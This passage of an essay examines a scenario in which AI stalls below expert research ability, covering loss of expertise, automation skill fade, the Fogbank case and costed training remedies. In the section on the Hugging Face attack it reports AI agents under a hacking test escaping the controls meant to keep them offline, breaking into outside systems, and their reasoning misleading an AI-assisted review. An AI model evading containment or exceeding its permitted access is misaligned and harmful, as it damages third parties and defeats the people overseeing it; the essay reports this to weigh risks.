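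The effect on wages would depend on where AI stalled. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include as an illustration, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. Workers could end up better off than they are now, with more economic power, if AI stalled before the collapse, but they could have very little if it stalled later.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind leave out opposition. In Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*, each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, and nothing counteracts this. Jedlička points out that people have often resisted or redirected new technologies, and that they react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that companies profiting from AI will use their money to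 influence politics and public opinion, which makes resistance harder.

Jedlička's objection is stronger in a plateau. Opponents would have years to organise, and the AI's mistakes would help them persuade others. Firms would also gain less by handing major decisions to an AI with worse judgment than a person. Even so, if a movement won a vote to put people back in charge of a service, it could find that hardly anyone knew how to run it.

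### What happens if progress resumes?

The riskiest time may come when a long stall ends. Suppose that AI takes over beginners' work in the illustrative field in year 0, entry halves, and AI then remains unable to choose or judge research until year 18. Events might go like this:

1. In years 0 to 8, the field has as many experts as before, so the cuts look harmless. Laboratories, hospitals and ministries connect AI to more of their work.
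2. In years 8 to 18, the number of experts falls from 3,000 to 2,500. AI keeps making the same kinds of mistake, which people have learned to work around, so they check it less carefully.
3. In year 18, someone finds the idea that AI research was missing. Developers have gone on building data centres in the meantime, so they can use it on a large scale almost immediately.
4. Over the next few months, developers sell the new AI as an upgrade. It inherits the old system's access to money, data and machinery, and people trust it because the old one was predictable. The standard safety tests look for faults that the old systems had.
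5. Governments and companies now have to judge whether the new AI is safe. Training more experts would take eight years, so they ask the older AI for help, although it was never good at judging research.

The remaining 2,500 experts could still do a great deal, so the loss of the other 500 is probably not the worst part. It would be worse if those who remained had little practice with unfamiliar faults, or if hospitals and ministries could no longer switch their AI off without closing down. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, similarly warn that if people and institutions become worse at making decisions, they are more likely to mismanage dangerous technology, including AI with harmful aims that nobody has recognised. Critch and Krueger recommend tracking abilities such as numeracy, literacy and attention span, so that people would notice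 a widespread decline.

The stall's effect on safety would then depend largely on how much of the earlier safety research applied to the new AI. If most of it applied, people would have 18 years of useful knowledge, which could easily outweigh the loss of one expert in six. But if the new AI worked so differently that the old findings no longer held, people would know little more about it than they would have in year 0, and they would have fewer experts and depend far more on AI.

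Researchers could prepare for this during a stall by writing safety tests that do not assume a particular kind of AI, and institutions could require a new system to earn its access from scratch. Both measures would cost little compared with training thousands of people, but somebody would have to maintain them for years while nothing seemed to be changing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A plateau in research ability would not remove the dangers that AI already poses. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to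 get past a hacking test.

OpenAI describes the main model involved as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also did badly in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough, since models of similar scale can differ in ability, but it suggests that an AI can break into another organisation's computers without being able to do research as well as an expert. Hacking suits such an AI because an attempt usually succeeds or fails quickly, and hundreds of copies can try at once.

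The incident also shows how much can depend on human judgement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. METR later used AI to help analyse what the agents had done. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the agents' own reasoning often swayed this analysis, and called it "very credulous". METR's researchers knew enough to notice this, but people who had always relied on such tools might not.

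People then discovered the attack and OpenAI contained the agents, which is somewhat reassuring. If AI stayed at that level for ten years, companies would have time to build much better containment. But AI could stall at research and keep improving at hacking, which provides the quick feedback that research lacks. Defenders would then benefit much less from the stall.

### A catastrophe in itself?

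Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, even if people remain comfortable, because humanity could no longer choose its own future. The best argument for treating a plateau as a catastrophic risk in its own right is that it could cause such a loss. If nobody could run essential services without AI, or teach anyone else to, society would have no way to recover from the AI's mistakes. Society could reach that point without a hostile AI or a sudden disaster.

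Two surveys of AI risks describe dangers that build up in this way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a series of lesser disruptions that weaken society until one event causes a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists enfeeblement, mass unemployment and the concentration of power among the risks that accumulate.

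The best argument on the other side is that people would have decades to reverse a shortage of experts. If entry to the illustrative field halved permanently, the field would shrink to 1,500 experts but never disappear. If entry stopped, the last expert would not retire until year 38. For the knowledge to be lost, almost every country would have to ignore rising pay and visible failures for nearly four decades, while AI remained stuck. A few countries or universities that kept training people could later teach the rest, although this would take many years.

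A long plateau would be dangerous mainly because it would worsen other risks, as Critch and Krueger's account of enfeeblement implies. If a company released an unsafe AI, an attack succeeded or an essential service failed, a shortage of experts could leave too few people able to prevent the harm or repair the damage. The plateau could become a catastrophe in its own right only if it lasted for most of a working lifetime and people hardly responded.

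A plateau would probably still be safer, while it lasted, than a rapid advance to AI that outwits everyone before people know how to control it. It would be even safer if people kept training experts, especially when AI began to improve again.

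## Can the supply of experts be protected, or rebuilt once lost?

American nuclear weapons designers were running short of successors by the early 1990s. The Cold War was over, the country had stopped testing its weapons, and experienced people were retiring. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked whether the ability to build such weapons could disappear if nobody passed it on.

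Nuclear weapons designers said in interviews that written records would not be enough to preserve their expertise. The weapons laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines that simulated an explosion, but the programs left out parts of the physics, and designers counted a prediction as good if the measured yield came within 25% of it. They needed judgement to know which results to trust. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed. MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that a new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee thought the country had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s.

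Some designers had a reason to stress judgement, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. The bomb's spread is evidence that depends less on their word. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists still had to repeat most of the calculations and experiments, and they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain took five years, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. But the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, so we can't tell from these delays how much difference personal teaching made.

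They do show that capable people can recreate a lost or secret skill with roughly the effort it first took. MacKenzie notes that the first test in each of the other countries seems to have worked.

### Making Fogbank again

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The United States stopped making Fogbank after the Cold War and dismantled the main plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it to extend their life. By then almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the agency had kept few records of the process, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors.

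NNSA knew this was a risk. It planned to practise in a small surviving pilot plant, then open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. But it moved money away from the pilot work in 2003, and the new plant opened about a year late. It had also considered an easier substitute in 2000 but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

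In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The cost overrun was $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay.

The new Fogbank lacked an impurity that the material needed and that the old process had left in, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which summarises a 2009 article from Los Alamos. Retired staff might not have been able to warn anyone, because they may never have known that the impurity mattered.

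The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that bad management, not a lack of expertise, caused the trouble. NNSA also denied having lost the recipe, though it admitted that retirements had made the work harder. GAO's timeline gives the argument some support, since the plant's opening and the warhead were delayed by almost exactly the same amount of time. But the late opening did so much harm because the staff needed time to relearn the process, and an experienced team would have needed less.

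The $69 million was about 2% of the refurbishment programme's budget of roughly $3 billion. Losing this expertise was embarrassing, but NNSA could recover because it had some records, a pilot plant, plenty of money and scientists in related fields, and it knew what it was trying to make. If scientists in a field lost their research judgement, they would have no specification for a good research question and might not notice that they were choosing bad ones.

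In another way, research would recover more easily. NNSA started with almost none of its old experts, while the illustrative field described earlier still has 2,500 of its 3,000 after ten years of halved entry, and beginners could learn directly from those who remain.

### Why does supervising a machine take more practice?

Even people who keep their jobs may lose the skill they need. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described operators who monitor an automatic process, such as one in a chemical plant, and take over when it fails. An experienced operator can bring the process to a new level smoothly in a few steps, while a novice keeps overshooting. But skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Operators also have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely, which takes more skill than running it normally.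 Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because the job provides so little practice.

The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies this to people who check language models' output. Suppose a scientist checks 500 AI-written analyses a year. If one in ten is wrong, she gets practice on 50 mistakes. If AI improves until only one in 250 is wrong, she sees two a year, and they are probably harder to spot. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned by running plants by hand, which their successors would not have done.

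Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades. In 2005 a software fault that had gone unnoticed for ten years let false acceleration readings reach the flight controls of a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777. The designers had never considered the sequence of failures that exposed the fault, so no crew could have rehearsed that sequence.

Pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. With the automation off, even the pilots who said they rarely practised could still control the aircraft well. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. If scientists are similar, those who stop writing code may still be able to write it years later but be worse at noticing that a result makes no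 sense. But all these pilots had first learned to fly by hand, so we can learn little from the study about people who never acquire the skill.

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged, but did not require, airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Later that year it required simulator training in stalls and in flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, and gave airlines until 2019 to comply. But in 2016 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the agency could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

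Compulsory training helps because no airline can save money by skipping it. Simulators help because instructors know the right response to each emergency they stage. Supervisors in science could plant errors in old data sets, but they can't stage a discovery that nobody has made. Most researchers also don't need a licence that an authority could take away.

### Who could pay for training?

Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes that other professions train beginners the way American hospitals train new doctors. Residents treat patients from the start, while senior doctors explain their reasoning and gradually give them more freedom. A junior lawyer would sit in on negotiations, practise courtroom arguments and slowly take over cases, instead of spending years on document review that AI can do.

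Public money is the main reason hospitals can afford to train residents. Federal and state governments spent over $16 billion on residencies in 2015, or about $135,000 for each of roughly 120,000 residents. Most of it came through Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The system has trained generations of doctors, but it is slow to change. In 1997 Congress capped the number of residencies that Medicare supports, and it has raised the cap only slightly since.

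Training modelled on medical residency may also cost more in other fields. Hospitals need residents' work, and nobody can practise medicine in the United States without some residency training. A law firm whose software drafts the contracts gets much less from a junior who watches negotiations, and it could hire experienced lawyers from elsewhere instead of training its own.

Brookings suggests a fund financed by firms that automate entry-level jobs, so that taxpayers do not pay for all this. Administrators would have to identify those firms, and a start-up that used AI from its first day would not count as one because it never had junior jobs to automate. A levy on every large employer's payroll avoids this problem, but it falls most heavily on firms that still employ many people.

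Brookings cites Britain's apprenticeship levy as a model. Large employers have paid it since 2017 and can recover the money only by spending it on approved training. In England, the number of people starting apprenticeships fell by about a quarter in the first full year, partly because other rules also changed. Employers there spent much of the money on existing staff, including managers. To protect the supply of new experts, a similar fund would have to pay only for training beginners.

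If AI soon surpassed experts, governments could close such a scheme to new entrants. They would lose what they had spent on people who hadn't finished training, minus the value of any work those people had done.

### Can employers promise to keep hiring?

Employers could protect training at no public cost by agreeing to keep hiring juniors. Suppose training a junior costs a firm $150,000, a trained person later earns her employer $250,000 more than her pay, and half of the people a firm trains leave for rivals. If every firm trains one person, each gains $100,000 on average, because trained people arriving from rivals replace those who leave. A firm that breaks the agreement while the others keep it gains $125,000, but if every firm breaks it, they all gain nothing.

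So a firm has a reason to make the promise and then quietly drop it. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether it had kept the promise, because it could hire the agreed number of juniors and teach them nothing useful. In February 2026 IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. This shows that at least one large employer sees a use for beginners, but the plan doesn't commit IBM to anything after 2026.

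In professional football, a club that signs a young player from abroad usually has to compensate the clubs that trained him. Similar fees between employers would remove much of the incentive to leave training to others, though they would also make it harder for young people to change jobs. If AI surpassed experts, firms could stop hiring trainees immediately, so little money would be wasted.

### Practice without AI, and practice with it

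A training programme can reserve some work for people to do by themselves. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator. She warned that a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

Having trainees do some work without AI reduces their output by a limited amount. Suppose a trainee works one day in five without AI and completes one unit of work that day. If AI doubles her daily output, she completes nine units a week instead of ten. If AI makes her ten times as productive, she completes 41 instead of 50. However good the AI becomes, she loses at most a fifth of her output. A laboratory with a deadline may still find that too much, so a university or professional body would probably have to require the practice.

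Airlines' simulator sessions are the nearest large-scale precedent for setting aside time to practice without AI. No trial has yet followed research trainees for years to find out how much unaided work they need. Casner's results suggest that trainees should spend this time on diagnosis, such as working out why an experiment failed, and that typing code by hand matters less. If AI surpassed experts in a few years, each trainee would have lost only some output by practicing unaided.

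*The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) proposes an apprenticeship in which beginners learn by using AI under human mentors. Employers would create protected junior posts with limited assignments that have real consequences. People would regularly review the juniors' work, and the juniors would study a shared collection of AI's past failures and learn set routines for checking its output.

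Their main example is an accountant they call Maya, who had three months to build a revenue analysis system with software she had never used. At first she pasted in ChatGPT's code, and nothing worked. She made progress when she started asking ChatGPT for the steps and compared its results with her own spreadsheets. Someone in an online group of fellow professionals also helped her organise the data.

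Maya had 15 years of accounting experience, so she could tell when the AI was wrong. A beginner doesn't know enough to do that. Rousse and Scapini therefore include human mentors in their proposal, but they have not tested it. Trials of tutoring tools have shown that AI can help people learn, but not that it can help them acquire judgement. The proposal would waste little if AI surpassed experts, because the tools are cheap and the juniors would be doing real work, but it depends on having enough mentors.

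### Should governments limit how good AI's advice is?

The most drastic remedy comes from the model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which very accurate AI advice makes people stop learning. According to MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), governments would first ban AI agents temporarily, so that people learned for themselves again and rebuilt their shared knowledge, and then permanently cap the accuracy of AI's advice. The ban comes first because a cap alone might not work once knowledge had dropped below the tipping point.

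The earlier numerical example shows why voters might object. With an AI accuracy of 6, people eventually make the right decision 60% of the time. Capping the accuracy at 2 would raise this to 82% in the long run. But the AI's advice would get worse immediately, while shared knowledge would take time to recover, so the first cohort under the cap would be right only about 55% of the time. Under a complete ban, that cohort would be right about 43% of the time. The next cohort would do better than 60% in both cases. The example has no tipping point, so a cap alone would be enough.

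A regulator would also need to know where to set the cap. The model treats accuracy as a single number, but a real AI system may be excellent at tax law and poor at diagnosing rashes. Nobody has measured how strongly people cut back their learning in either field. Under a cap, a doctor would have to tell a patient that better advice existed but was illegal. The cap also wouldn't stop people from using open models they had already downloaded.

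No government has tried a cap on accuracy. Italy came closest to a ban when its privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time. A long ban would probably need the cooperation of many countries.

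If AI were about to surpass experts, a permanent cap could keep it in the range where the plateau scenario does its harm. A government could exempt AI that makes its own discoveries, but it would then have to distinguish such a system from one that only gives good advice. Compulsory training, which in the model limits the loss of shared knowledge, looks like a better use of the same political effort.

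### What is the insurance worth?

For decades, the American nuclear weapons laboratories have paid to keep experts whose full skill they hope never to use. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that scientists at Los Alamos feared the country would be unable to maintain its weapons in 10 or 20 years unless somebody recorded what the designers knew. The government also paid for supercomputers and for experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes how these tools helped the laboratories recruit and train a new generation, and how senior managers came to see them as a way to build and test judgement. Others dispute that the tools can do this, and only a nuclear test could fully settle the question. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) is still working out how to preserve this knowledge and train successors.

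Training researchers whom AI may replace is similar insurance. Whether it is worth buying depends on how soon AI might surpass them. Suppose training costs $100,000 a year for eight years and leads to a 30-year career, with either cut short if AI surpasses experts. The last column of the table shows how much value an expert must add each year, beyond her pay and what relying on AI would provide, to cover the cost of her training.

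| Chance each year that AI surpasses experts | Expected years of training | Expected years of work as an expert | Value needed per year of expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 30 | $27,000 |
| 5% | 6.7 | 10.4 | $65,000 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 4.1 | $138,000 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 0.8 | $497,000 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 0.2 | $1.6 million |

The calculation leaves out interest, which would raise the value needed, and the useful work that trainees do, which would lower it. At a 10% chance, training still makes sense for many scientists. At 20%, it makes sense only for those who could prevent very expensive mistakes. Someone with a 1 in 140 chance each year of preventing an overrun as large as Fogbank's would barely qualify. Even at 30%, training might make sense for those who judge the safety of powerful AI systems.

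Training too many experts is also quicker to correct than training too few. A country can stop overtraining the next year, although the trainees will have lost part of their careers. If it has trained too few, it must wait eight years for more, however much it spends, unless it takes them from somewhere else.

The first few experts a field keeps are worth more than the last few, so a government unsure about AI could pay for a small reserve. The next table shows how long rebuilding the illustrative field to at least 3,000 experts would take if each expert trained two people every eight years. These estimates exclude retirements, which would slow the rebuilding.

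| Experts kept in reserve | Beginners needed per year | Yearly cost of training | Years to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 2 | $1.3 million | 32 |
| 500 | About 17 | $13 million | 16 |
| 1,500 | 50 | $40 million | 8 |

A reserve of 50 people, about the number of good weapons designers in the late 1980s, would be very cheap and would keep the knowledge alive, but the field would take a generation to recover. A reserve ten times as large would halve the recovery time, and $13 million a year is a modest price for that. If AI tutors allowed each expert to train four people instead of two, even the smallest reserve could rebuild the field in 24 years.
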